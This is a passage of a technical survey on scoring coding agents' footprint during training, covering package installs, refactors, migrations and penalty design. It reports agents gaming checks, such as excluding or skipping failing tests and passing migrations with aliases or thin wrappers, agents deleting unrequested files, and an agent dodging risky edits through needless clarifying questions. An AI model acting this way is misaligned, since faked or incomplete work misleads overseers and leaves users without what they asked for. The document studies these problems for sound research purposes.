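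Deciding how heavily to weigh each privilege also takes judgment. An independent rater classified 82% of 150 tools the same way as Parkinson and colleagues, who labeled each tool's privilege as read, write or administer. For permissions, Xu recommends showing the minimal alternatives to whoever approves the request and letting that person choose. A trainer could do the same for a sample of tasks and use the choices to set the preference, rather than taking it from whichever solution came first.

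## How much change does an install need?

The time-zone example counted a new package as one item, but installing a package usually changes much more. A package manager, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript, also installs the packages that the new one depends on, and their dependencies in turn. The new package and all these dependencies make up its dependency closure. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a study of ten package ecosystems in which a single declared dependency led to a median of 8 to 10 further packages. One command can add thousands of files that the agent never chose individually, so the number of files added is a poor measure of whether the agent overstepped.

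### Following one package

Flask is a Python framework for building web applications. Installing it with pip can add seven packages, because the *Installation* guide for Flask 3.1 lists six that pip installs along with Flask: Werkzeug, Jinja, MarkupSafe, ItsDangerous, Click and Blinker. The version 2.0 guide lists all of these except Blinker, so the same command can install a different number of packages a few years later.

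pip can produce this list without installing anything. Its report marks each package as either requested by name or pulled in by another package. In the example in pip's *Installation Report*, a request for two packages, pydantic and packaging, leads to four installs. Pydantic also has a dependency that it needs only on Python versions before 3.7, and two more that it needs only for optional features. The pydantic file in the example is a build for Linux and Python 3.10, so a different computer may receive different files.

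An installer also leaves records. Python's *PEP 376* specifies a RECORD file, which lists an installed package's files, and an optional REQUESTED file, which marks packages that someone asked for explicitly. A program can use these records to trace most of the new files back to a handful of packages. However, the REQUESTED mark shows only that somebody named the package in a command, so an unrelated package that the agent installs by name gets the same mark as Flask.

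### Changes outside the project

Flask can be installed inside a virtual environment, a folder that keeps a project's packages separate from the rest of the computer. Some installs also add files outside that folder. Playwright, a tool for testing websites, needs specific versions of browsers. According to Playwright's *Browsers* guide, its default install command downloads Chromium, Firefox and WebKit into a cache folder in the user's home directory. In the guide's example, they take up 281, 187 and 180 megabytes. If a task needs only Chromium, the other two add 367 megabytes that the task doesn't need, which the agent could have avoided by naming the browser in the command.

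The same guide describes other lasting changes. One option installs system packages, and installing Google Chrome through Playwright overrides the copy already on the computer. Playwright also deletes browser versions that none of its installations still need, so an update can remove files even if the agent never runs a delete command.

An install therefore involves four quantities, and a reference install predicts some of them much better than others:

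| Quantity | Examples | How well a reference install predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Packages requested | Flask | Well, if the agent takes the same approach |
| Packages those require | Six for Flask 3.1, five for Flask 2.0 | Well for the same versions and system, otherwise roughly |
| Files the installer generates | Package files, caches, a lockfile recording exact versions | Poorly, because they vary with the operating system, the date and what is already in the cache |
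| Lasting changes outside the project | Global packages, browsers, services, shell settings | The kinds of change fairly well, but not their location or number |

The starting state matters for all but the first. *OdysseyArena* (2026) includes a simulated package manager in which an install can upgrade, downgrade or remove existing packages, as real installs sometimes do. So the same command can be harmless on one computer but break an existing project on another.

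Ordinary logs can also leave out these changes. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes agent software whose list of changed files omits anything changed through the shell, including package installs. To find these changes, a trainer has to compare the installed packages and relevant folders before and after each attempt.

### What setup benchmarks measure

*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Moghaddam, 2025) tests agents on 93 tasks that start from a bare Linux system. The agent has to install packages, resolve version conflicts, set up databases or configure background services, and a fixed command then checks whether the result works. The coding agent OpenHands succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of repository setup tasks and 20.0% to 53.3% of local database tasks.

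Another early benchmark, *EnvBench* (2025), covered 329 Python repositories and 665 for Java and related languages. Its best method configured 6.69% of the Python repositories and 29.47% of the others. Reported success rates for more recent agents are much higher, although on different sets of repositories. On 212 repositories from three benchmarks, *BootstrapAgent* (2026) reports a gain of 8.5 percentage points over the system in *HerAgent* (2026), which had the best earlier results on them. This implies a rise from about 84% to 93%.

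These rates measure only whether a setup works, so they can miss unnecessary packages. *SetupX* (2026) scores 100 Python repositories on five checks, including whether the modules are available and the dependencies are consistent, but an extra package that conflicts with nothing would probably pass all five. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) comes closer to measuring excess, because it evaluates individual steps and counts unnecessary dependencies as a type of error.

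Arora and colleagues compared agents with people and found that 38% to 89% of the agents' actions were unnecessary relative to "optimal human behavior". An optimal person presumably knows which files to read and which packages to install, so this standard has the same weakness as the other sequences from practiced people. The comparison also counts actions rather than changes, so it doesn't show how much the agents installed beyond what the tasks needed.

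Agents can also change too little. Arora and colleagues report that agents sometimes made only temporary changes, which left the user without a working setup. For example, an agent might add a tool to the search path of its own shell session, so the tool stops working when the session ends. A penalty on every lasting change would encourage this mistake.

### Flagging every added or deleted file

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures changes more directly. Like OverEager-Gen, it gives agents harmless requests in scenarios with traps, but it also compares the files in the workspace before and after the run. A run counts as overeager if the agent sets off a trap or if at least one file appears or disappears without the user asking for it.

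The researchers tested four agents with five models each, 500 times per combination. Of the 10,000 runs, 1,951 (19.51%) were overeager by this definition. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

The file rule is too broad for installs. It counts any difference between the two sets of files, with no stated exemption for caches, lockfiles or other generated files. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that it counts additions and deletions the user would have accepted. Taken literally, it flags an agent that installs Flask in a virtual environment inside the workspace, as well as one whose test run leaves a folder of compiled Python files. It therefore favors the less tidy option of installing Flask for the whole computer, which leaves the workspace unchanged and which only a trap could catch.

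This rule probably accounts for most of the 19.51%. In the logs of 16 of the 20 combinations, the average share of runs that set off a trap stayed between 1.6% and 6.5% during sampling. Some of the remaining runs surely involved real overreach, such as deleting a user's file, but the total doesn't show how many.

The rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because SNARE looks for scenarios that cause trouble. It samples scenario types more often if they cause more trouble, and it adds pressure, such as a claim that a demonstration starts in five minutes. It can also add the phrase "Feel free to clean up anything else", which arguably gives the agent permission to delete an old file.

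### Three baselines on the Flask install

Suppose the task is to install Flask 3.1 in a project's virtual environment, and four attempts all produce a working application. The human reference dates from Flask 2.0 and contains six packages. The fixed budget is nine packages, because the rule of Abdelaziz and colleagues adds half the reference count as slack.

| Attempt | Packages added | Excess over the human reference | Excess over the smallest attempt | Excess over the budget |
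|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean install | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Clean install and one unneeded package | 8 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Clean install and an unneeded package with two dependencies | 10 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Flask alone, because its dependencies were already present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human reference penalizes the clean install for Blinker, which pip added automatically. The trainer can fix this by rerunning the reference install with the same versions and starting system the agent gets. The reference then contains seven packages, and the excesses take their correct values of 0, 1, 3 and 0.

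The smallest attempt is a much worse baseline here. It was the last attempt, and it added only one package because something else had already installed the other six. With a penalty of 0.05 for each package beyond that one, the four rewards are 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 1.00. They average 0.725, so the faultless clean install gets an advantage of −0.025. Training would slightly discourage the clean install and reinforce the last attempt, which was just lucky.

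Caches can cause the same problem, and developers often share them between runs to save time. Poehnelt's *caching playwright in github actions* describes a build that downloads Playwright's browsers and system packages when the browser cache is empty, but installs only the system packages when the browsers are already cached. The second install downloads far less, but it depends on an earlier run having downloaded the browsers. On a computer with an empty cache, the same short install would leave the tests without browsers.

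The trainer can reset the system before every attempt, which makes the footprints comparable. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) returned to the same 91 packages after each project and verified the reset. The trainer can also replay the agent's setup in a fresh container and accept it only if it still works, which is how BootstrapAgent defines success. This catches setups that work only because of leftovers.

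The fixed budget correctly allows the clean install but fails to flag the attempt with one stray package. The slack also grows with the size of the install, so the same rule would leave room for 100 unneeded packages if the reference had 200. A count also can't distinguish a needed package from an unneeded one. One of SNARE's scenarios involves typosquatting, in which an attacker gives a package a name similar to that of a popular one. If an agent installed the attacker's package instead of the real one, the count could still match the reference.

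### Charging for what lies outside the closure

A fairer measure would allow the whole dependency closure and penalize only what the agent adds beyond it. No one appears to have trained an agent this way, though *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) recommends that future systems use rewards that take dependencies into account.

For a Python task, the procedure could work like this:

1. The trainer lists the packages that the task requires directly, using the user's request or a checked reference solution.
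2. A dry run of pip computes their closure with the same Python version, operating system and package index as the agent's. An option to ignore what is already installed keeps leftovers from shrinking the list.
3. After each attempt, a program lists the packages that the agent added, changed or removed.
4. Packages in the closure are free, along with their files, caches and lockfile entries. Each added package outside the closure carries a penalty.
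5. The program checks separately for lasting changes outside the project.

The penalty would then be

penalty = *a* × packages added outside the closure + *b* × unneeded lasting changes outside the project

where *a* and *b* are weights that the trainer chooses. In the Flask example, the four attempts have 0, 1, 3 and 0 packages outside the closure. The attempt that relied on leftovers no longer affects the others, because the closure doesn't depend on what any attempt did. A typosquatted package falls outside the closure by name, even though it wouldn't raise the count.

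The second term deals with an agent that installs Flask globally, so that all seven packages are in the closure but in the wrong place. For lasting changes, a list of permitted kinds works better than a count, much like the authority envelopes of Tu and Tu. A Playwright task might permit Chromium in the browser cache and the system packages it needs, but not a new line in the user's shell settings. A task that asks for a tool to be available in every new terminal would have to permit that line. A reasonable rule for upgrades and removals of existing packages is to accept them only if a reference install on the same starting system makes them too.

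The result depends heavily on the list in the first step. If the trainer accepted whatever the agent requested, an agent could install an enormous framework for a trivial job without being penalized for any of its closure. Taking the list from the project's own files is also unreliable. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks, a common format for data analysis, didn't document their external dependencies. A closure computed from such a project would be too small, so the trainer would penalize packages that the code needs. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* found that files written by agents both omit required packages and include unnecessary ones.

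To check the list with a removal test, the trainer can leave out one direct requirement at a time, rebuild the environment and rerun the success check. This needs one rebuild per direct requirement instead of one per package in the closure. A weak check will still miss packages that only untested code uses. If either of two packages would work, the trainer needs a separate closure for each, just as with references.

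The closure is also larger than what the program uses. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* cites an analysis of Maven, a package manager for Java, that found 75% of dependencies were bloated. Penalizing an agent for these dependencies makes little sense when it has no choice of package, because the package's maintainers chose them. When the agent has a choice, a small penalty on the size of the closure could favor the lighter package, but the trainer would have to decide how much a smaller install is worth compared with a better-maintained one.

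## How can broad migrations and refactors be judged fairly?

When an agent installs a package, the trainer can use the dependency closure to see which changes the task needs. Most refactors and migrations have no such list, even though they can legitimately change hundreds of files.

A refactor changes how code is organized but not what it does. Renaming a function is a refactor, and so is replacing ten copies of the same code with one shared function. A library or language migration replaces something the program depends on, such as its web framework or programming language, and should also preserve the program's behavior. A data migration changes stored records, for example by converting every phone number in a customer database to international format. The penalties in earlier sections come mostly from experiments on small repairs, and Zhu and colleagues excluded refactors from their experiments.

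### Five extra files in a large rename

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a function that appears at 140 places in 60 files, counting its definition. The agent renames all 140 and also reformats five unrelated files, so it changes 65 files. A budget of 60 files plus 10% slack allows 66, so the agent isn't penalized for the extra five. Removing the slack would catch this agent but not one that skips five of the 60 files and reformats five unrelated ones, because that agent changes exactly 60.

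Counting changed lines instead of files can help. The rename changes about 140 lines, so a budget of 154 lines would catch the reformatting of five whole files. But 14 spare lines are still enough to disable a security check, and larger refactors leave more room. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 170 refactors from real projects, which change 11.5 source files and 262 lines on average. The largest moves NASA's F Prime flight software to a new header file. It changes 244 files, counting tests, but adds and removes only 1,105 lines. Slack of 10% would allow 24 extra files or 110 extra lines.

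The size of a reference solution also predicts the size of a successful patch better on some benchmarks than on others. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared agents' patches with the references on five benchmarks of bug fixes and new features. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 1,083 of the 2,487 tasks. Its successful patches tended to be larger than the reference on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench, whether measured in files, lines or functions. On the other three benchmarks, the typical patch was about the size of the reference.

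The design of the two benchmarks may explain part of the difference. FeatBench gives the agent no hints about how to implement a feature. FeatureBench removes working code from a project and asks the agent to restore it. Comments and documentation make up 33.8% of its reference lines, and an agent can probably leave them out without failing a test. Those omissions don't explain why the agent also changed fewer files and functions. It may have found more compact solutions, or the tests may have missed incomplete ones.

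How closely the number of changed files matches the reference also varies by model. Among successful patches, 54% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 changed about as many files as the reference, compared with 17% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the successful patches from three Qwen models changed more than twice as many files as the reference. Shayanfar and colleagues didn't study refactors. The size of a simple rename is probably easier to predict than that of a new feature, but the size of a redesign may not be.

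### Why removal tests fail on refactors

In a compiled language such as Java, undoing one renamed call leaves a call to a function that no longer exists, so the program won't compile and the change looks needed. In Python, the program fails only when it reaches that line, so a renamed call that no test runs looks unneeded. Undoing all 140 changes restores the original program, which passes its old tests, so the whole task looks unneeded. Delta debugging assumes that the starting point fails the check, but here it passes.

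A cleanup of duplicate code fails the removal test even when the test undoes one change at a time. Suppose ten files each contain the same function for formatting dates, and an agent replaces the copies with one shared function. Undoing the change in any of the files restores its own copy, and every test still passes. Once the removal procedure has restored all ten copies, nothing uses the shared function, so the procedure removes that too.

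Bug fixes and new features don't have this problem because their tests normally fail on the original code, which is why Goel and colleagues could measure necessity on DeepSWE.

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE Refactor Bench* that when a migration must preserve a program's behavior, the original program passes every correct test of that behavior. An agent that returns the project unchanged therefore gets a perfect score, a problem they call "blindness". Adding more tests of the program's behavior doesn't fix this.

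The success check therefore has to test the requested structure as well as the behavior. For the rename, it could require that the tests pass, the old name is gone, and the new name appears at all 140 places. Undoing one call or the whole rename would then fail the check in either language. Undoing the reformatting would still pass, so the reformatting would correctly count as excess. For the duplicate code, the check could require that no copies of the old function remain. With a check like this, removal tests should work on refactors, although no one appears to have tried it.

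### Checks that look at structure

Several benchmarks already test structure, though to score agents rather than to train them. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 refactoring tasks for Python projects, with reference solutions that change 4.3 files on average and 31 at most. Its tests parse the edited files and check for the requested structure, such as a function in its new location, without requiring the same text as the reference. But they don't run the program, so a patch with the right structure could pass even if it broke something.

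Hong and colleagues test both. Their 20 tasks are migrations of whole projects, such as rewriting a C library in Rust or moving a website from Vue to React. A submission goes through three stages:

1. A language model reads the old and new code and answers questions about whether the migration really happened. One failed question rejects the submission.
2. A fixed set of tests compares the new program's behavior with the original's. There are 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks, and a submission has to pass all of those for its task.
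3. Six other agents spend up to an hour each looking for a difference in behavior that the fixed tests missed. Each has to support its finding with a test that the original passes and the submission fails.

Eight models made 520 attempts, and 340 passed the first stage. Of those 340, 252 failed at least one fixed test. Of the 180 that failed the first stage, 30 passed every fixed test without completing the migration. Those 30 are about a quarter of the 118 attempts that passed every fixed test, so a trainer needs to check that the migration is complete as well as run the fixed tests. Only 28 attempts passed all three stages. The models date from mid-2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

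The model that judges structure also makes mistakes. Two software engineering researchers independently reviewed 156 of the submissions and considered 89 genuine migrations. The judge rejected 14 of those 89 and accepted 2 of the 67 that the reviewers rejected. A strict judge is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, but in training, wrongly rejecting about one in six genuine migrations would discourage some good work.

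*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) grades each of its 70 refactoring tasks with both tests and a checklist. A model uses the checklist to judge whether the patch achieves the requested structure, removes the old code, and avoids listed mistakes such as breaking an interface. Every model compared would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks if only the tests counted, but the best agent passed 48.6% once the checklist was included. *SmellBench* (2026) reports that most models passed over 80% of its tests, so tests alone did little to distinguish good refactoring from bad.

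### Small patches that pass the tests

Using the smallest successful attempt as the baseline is especially risky for these tasks. Instead of renaming the function, an agent can add an alias, a single line that lets programs call the old function by its new name. Tests that use either name will pass, and the agent has changed one file instead of 60. If the trainer uses the alias as the baseline, the OTC-GRPO formula gives it a reward of 1.00 and the complete rename 0.05.

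Agents can take similar shortcuts in a language migration. Hong and colleagues describe submissions in which the agent copied the C code into a file with a new extension, or wrote a thin layer of Rust that passed every call to the old C code. In others, the agent rewrote some functions and left the rest calling the old implementation.

Some false successes are large enough that a size comparison wouldn't reveal them. Five attempts to migrate the text parser cmark from C to Rust passed all the fixed tests and seven of the eight questions about the migration. They failed the remaining one because they translated the C statement by statement and kept its manual memory management, so the new code lacked the safety that was the reason for moving to Rust.

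A compatibility layer, which keeps the old interface working alongside the new one, can also be the right solution. If the renamed function belongs to a library that other companies use, removing the old name would break their programs. A careful developer would therefore rename every use inside the project and keep an alias for outside users. The alias is then part of the necessary footprint. It is an evasion if the user asked for the old code to be removed, or if the agent added it to avoid updating the project's own calls.

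One task from Raghavendra and colleagues shows the difference. The agent had to replace a two-step procedure in the load-testing tool k6 with a single new method, and the instructions explicitly required it to delete the old SetMain method and two related fields. Claude Opus 4.7 did so and passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left all the old code in place. Its version also failed a test, but without the deletions it would have been incomplete even if it had worked.

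The right judgment is less clear when the request is vague. In one version of the *CodeTaste* benchmark (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), the request only named an area to improve, in 38 characters on average, and an agent sometimes built a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. A user might have accepted the layer as a temporary step, so a trainer should state whether such a layer is allowed before penalizing an agent for building it.

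Agents can also make a migration look successful by weakening the tests. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to move 228 Java projects from Java 8 to newer versions. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the build settings to exclude two failing tests. In another, GPT-4.1 made a test skip itself on newer versions of Java. Both changes are much smaller than fixing the incompatibility would be.

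To catch such shortcuts, May and colleagues also measure test coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. A migration fails if coverage drops by more than 5 percentage points. They chose this threshold after classifying 50 attempts by hand. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, while every drop above 5 points came from an agent gaming the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the tests on 63.2% of the projects, but met both the test and coverage requirements on only 52.3%. The rule still misses some gaming, because many of the gamed attempts lowered coverage by less than 5 points.

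### The same project can need two different migrations

The necessary footprint also depends on what the user means by "migrate". *MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines two levels for moving a project from Java 8 to Java 17. After a minimal migration, the project must build and pass its tests on Java 17. The compiled files must have the Java 17 version number, which catches an agent that keeps producing Java 8 files. The test methods must keep their names, and the number of tests that run must not decrease. A maximal migration must also update the project's dependencies to their latest major versions, using a fixed list for the 240 most common ones.

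An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved a minimal migration on 71.67% of 300 projects but a maximal one on only 15.33%. When the instructions also asked it to update the dependencies, the maximal rate rose to 45.67%, and adding a tool for looking up the latest versions raised it to 53.33%. Much of the original gap therefore came from the request rather than a lack of ability. Updating every dependency may be overreaching if the request was for Java 17 alone, but it is part of the task if the request was for both.

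Liu and colleagues have no reference patches, so they can't say how large either migration should be. *JMigBench* (2026) pairs Java 8 functions with migrated Java 11 versions, which allows a direct comparison with human-written code. But single functions leave out most of the build settings and dependencies that make a whole-project migration broad.

### Agents often change too little

A penalty on size would also encourage a common failure, which is changing too little. Shi and colleagues found that incomplete refactoring was the main reason agents failed their tasks. About 90% of the reference solutions changed 20 files or fewer, while 90% of the patches from the two agents they examined changed about 10 or fewer. The agents often edited the central files correctly but missed other calls, settings and tests that also had to change. Gautam and colleagues saw the same problem in older agents,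 which left target files unedited even when the instructions named them.

Agents seem particularly prone to leaving old code behind. In Thillen and colleagues' detailed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced 79.0% of the new code patterns the benchmark tests for but fully removed only 62.6% of the old ones. It added slightly more lines than the human developers did and removed half as many. GPT-5.2 did much better, introducing 89.6% of the new patterns and fully removing 88.7% of the old ones. Deleting old code adds to the footprint, so a penalty on all changed lines would make this problem worse.

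### Defining scope with a rule

It is fairer to define what the request covers, then count separately the required changes the agent missed and the changes it made outside that scope. For the rename, the rule is "every reference to this function", which gives a list of 140 places. A compiler or code editor can often produce such a list. A text search is less reliable because an unrelated function may have the same name.

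Thillen and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 100 refactors whose reference solutions change an average of 91.5 files and 2,605 lines. For each task, a coding agent writes "old" patterns for code that should disappear and "new" patterns for code that should appear. The benchmark keeps an old pattern only if it matches the original project and not the developers' finished version, and a new pattern only if the reverse is true. A task has 81 patterns on average, most of them for old code.

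One task replaces a general function for reading an application's state with more specific ones. The new pattern accepts any function whose name starts with "use" and ends with "Store", so two agents can choose different names and both match. A second model screened the patterns to remove those that enforced an arbitrary choice, but it missed some. When an expert reviewed a sample of 30, 5 of the 19 patterns that the model had kept were too restrictive.

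The main score multiplies the test result, which is 1 or 0, by the share of patterns the agent satisfied. An agent that changes nothing passes the tests but satisfies no patterns, so it scores 0. GPT-5.2 averaged 69.6%.

Thillen and colleagues measure unrelated changes separately with a score they call precision, the share of an agent's changed lines that match a pattern. The developers' own patches average only 48.5%, so a line that matches no pattern isn't necessarily excess, and many such lines probably support the refactor. The five agents tested scored between 47.3% and 52.8% on the detailed tasks, which suggests the agents didn't make far more unrelated changes than the developers.

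However, a smaller overstep would barely change precision. Adding 100 unrelated lines to a patch of 2,000 lowers it from 48.5% to 46.2%, which is within the averages' margin of error of about 5 points. The measure also excludes changes to whitespace, documentation and settings. If the agent in the rename example had only changed the spacing in the five extra files, its precision would have stayed the same.

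| Source | Typical reference | Detects incomplete change? | Detects unrelated change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | 4.3 files | Yes, through tests of structure | No |
| Shi and colleagues | 11.5 source files | Only if a test fails | Only if a test fails |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 35 to 2,073 lines | Yes, including leftover code | Only mistakes on the checklist |
| Thillen and colleagues | 91.5 files | Yes, through code patterns | Measured, but not part of the main score |
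| Hong and colleagues | No fixed size | Yes, through an audit | Only if behavior changes |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Partly, through version checks | No |
| May and colleagues | None | Partly, through tests and coverage | No |

### Applying the rule to the rename

A trainer could extend the score of Thillen and colleagues with a penalty for files changed outside the rule:

reward = tests × (places changed correctly / places covered) − 0.05 × files changed outside the rule

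Here "tests" is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. The table compares this with the 66-file budget for five attempts that all pass the tests:

| Attempt | Files changed | Files over budget | Places missed | Files outside the rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rename | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Complete rename, five unrelated files reformatted | 65 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Rename in 55 files, an alias for 12 calls in the other five, five unrelated files reformatted | 60 | 0 | 12 | 5 | 0.66 |
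| Alias only | 1 | 0 | 140 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Text replacement that also renames an unrelated function in eight other files | 68 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.60 |

The first four attempts all fall within the budget, including the one that renamed nothing, whereas the rule distinguishes all five. The deduction would need a cap, as with other excess penalties.

The formula gives partial credit for an incomplete rename, which helps an agent learn on tasks it can't yet finish. But an agent that converts 90% of the places gets almost the full reward. Once the agent can complete such tasks, a trainer could require it to convert every place, much as Hong and colleagues require every check to pass.

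Some changes outside the list will still be necessary, because a code editor can miss places where a program builds the function's name from pieces of text while it runs, or where a settings file refers to it. The trainer can run a removal test on each change outside the list, using both the tests and the structural check, and add the necessary ones to the list. For the attempt with five reformatted files, this takes five extra runs instead of 65. The removal test can still miss necessary changes in untested code, so a person should review the list for tasks that the trainer will use many times.

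For other refactors, the list is harder to produce. *SmellBench* gets it by adding flaws to clean code from real projects, much as Zhu and colleagues planted bugs, so the places that need refactoring are known in advance. It then scores how accurately an agent finds them. For a framework migration, the rule could cover every use of the old framework, along with the settings and tests that depend on it. New files are harder to list because their number depends on the design, so a trainer could accept any file that the migrated program uses and penalize only unused ones.

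No one appears to have trained an agent with separate penalties for missing places it should have changed and for making changes outside the task. Thillen and colleagues' results show that researchers can automate much of the scoring, but they don't show that training on those scores would make agents more careful.

### Requests with no clear boundary

A request such as "clean up this code" doesn't define a set of places to change. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) studied what happens when a user repeatedly asks an agent to refactor. Only 7.2% to 20.6% of the resulting changes, depending on the model, were recognized refactoring operations such as renaming, moving or merging code. Most were ordinary edits, and the models added more code than they removed. Such a task may have no definite end, so an estimate of *N* would mean little.

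A human patch is also a weak guide here, because another developer might reasonably have improved something else. When GPT-5.2 was given only a general area to work on, it scored 7.9% on Thillen and colleagues' measure, partly because it made reasonable choices that differed from the human developer's. Having the agent write a plan before editing raised the score to 15.1%.

A plan could also define the scope. The agent would list the places it intends to change, the user would approve or shorten the list, and the trainer would then penalize missed places and changes outside the list, as for the rename. Without the user's approval, an agent could avoid every penalty by proposing to change everything. This use of plans is untested.

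### Data migrations

The same approach suits stored data, where the rule is a condition the records must meet. Yin and colleagues' web tasks already use it on a smaller scale.

Suppose a database has 200,000 customers, and 150,000 of their phone numbers lack a country code. The task is to add the missing codes. One agent updates exactly those 150,000 rows. A second does the same but first copies the whole table as a backup. A third adds the code to every number, so 50,000 numbers now have it twice.

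| Attempt | Rows changed or added | Rows missed | Rows wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates the 150,000 rows | 150,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Updates the 150,000 rows after a backup | 350,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Updates all 200,000 rows | 200,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

A penalty on the total number of rows would be larger for the backup than for the damage. If the reference solution had no backup, the excess would be 200,000 rows for the careful agent and 50,000 for the careless one. Training on that penalty would teach agents to skip backups.

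The trainer could instead exempt a backup if it is in an approved location, is no easier to access than the original, and restores the data correctly, which the trainer can test on a copy of the database. Without these conditions, an agent could copy customer data anywhere and call it a backup. A copy of a source file doesn't need the exemption if the project's version history already preserves the file, because the copy adds clutter without much protection.

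The number of rows changed is also a poor measure of whether a mistake can be repaired. Adding a country code is usually easy to undo, but merging two customer records, which removes only one row, can't be undone without a copy of the originals. The trainer should therefore penalize changes outside the rule more heavily when they are irreversible, and may want to reject an attempt that deletes even one unrelated record. To check whether a change is reversible, the trainer can run the agent's undo procedure on a test database and compare the result with the original.

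Some safe migrations temporarily need a larger footprint than the final result suggests. To change how phone numbers are stored, a team may add a new column, fill it while the old one stays in use, and delete the old one only after every program has switched over. A check at the end of the first stage, when the new column has been filled, should accept both columns, while a check at the end of the whole migration should require the old one to be gone. The task therefore has to specify which stage the agent should complete. Otherwise, an agent that deletes the old column too early will look tidier than one that waits.

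## What useful work do agents drop when excess is penalized?

An agent can shrink its footprint by skipping the backup before a data migration, and can shrink it most by giving up. A smaller footprint therefore doesn't show that a penalty is working. The agent may be doing less surplus work, but it may also be skipping useful checks or abandoning tasks.

### Telling restraint from neglect

A trainer can tell these responses apart by tracking four things:

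| What the agent does | Unneeded changes | Checks before finishing | Success on strict hidden tests | Attempts that end without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does less surplus work | Fall | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Skips useful checks | Steady | Fall | Likely to fall | Steady |
| Abandons tasks | Fall | Fall | Falls | Rise |

A program can count checks from the agent's transcripts. *LEGO-RL* (2026) records whether an agent reproduces the failure before editing, reads back a file it has edited, and runs the tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) detects abandonment by recording whether an agent tries again after a failed submission. Its agents gave up at least 9% of the time early in training, but almost always tried again by the end.

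The trainer also needs a comparison run without the penalty, because the amount of checking can change during training for other reasons. In *LEGO-RL*, the share of attempts that ran the tests rose from 85.0% to 93.6%. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), average test runs per attempt fell from 2.87 to 1.58 in one GRPO run, and the researchers didn't establish why.

Agents can also avoid useful work by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor, which makes a coding agent called Composer, based part of its reward on the edits the agent made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. Asking is the right response to an ambiguous request, so a trainer should track how often the agent asks when the request is already clear.

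### Penalizing forbidden steps

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the reward for success and adds a penalty for each action that breaks a fixed rule. The rules forbid actions such as running a destructive command, repeating a request that was just refused, or changing a file without reading it. The penalty applies only to the tokens of the offending action. A required step, such as reading a file before changing it, earns a credit.

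They trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line shell, and averaged the results over five random seeds:

| | Reward for success only | Success reward and rule penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

Harmful actions fell almost sixfold, and the agent didn't become passive. But both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, so we can infer little about how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success. The 2.5-point difference in success is well within the variation between seeds. If it were real, though, it would mean the penalty eliminated a fifth of the successes.

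Counting productive actions can't settle this either. In a separate experiment on software repair, Li and Shi gave an 8-billion-parameter model credits for running tests and making edits. It took 6.5 and 11.4 productive actions per attempt in two runs, compared with 1.5 when only success was rewarded, but still solved essentially nothing. Li and Shi acknowledge that the credits account for part of the increase.

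Li and Shi's simulated administration and customer-service tasks give better evidence that agents can keep doing useful work under such penalties. In them, the trained agents broke almost no rules, kept a high success rate and took about as many actions as before. However, Li and Shi designed these tasks around the rules.

This method penalizes rule violations without estimating what a task needs, so it can supplement an estimate of *N* but can't replace one. An agent can reformat five unrelated files without penalty because no rule forbids it, while an agent asked to delete a database could be penalized for doing so.

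A penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose four attempts all fail, and each broken rule incurs a penalty of 0.1. Three attempts break one, two and three rules, and the fourth does nothing. The average reward is −0.15, so the idle attempt, with a reward of 0, gets the highest advantage, +0.15. When Li and Shi trained a theorem prover with a penalty for errors and no reward for success, it stopped solving anything in all three runs. A penalty on excess carries the same risk unless it has a safeguard like PRepair's accuracy threshold.

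A poorly chosen rule can also make an agent drop useful work. In simulated airline customer service, a rule like "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making risky calls altogether, including those the customer needed.

### Penalties that start too early

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that a strong penalty early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. Their method, EAPO, makes the penalty depend on how often the agent already succeeds. Of the 16 attempts at each question, at least two have no access to tools, which shows whether the model can answer without them. The reward for a correct attempt is then multiplied by

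*d* + (1 − *d*) × exp(−β(*m* − *n*))

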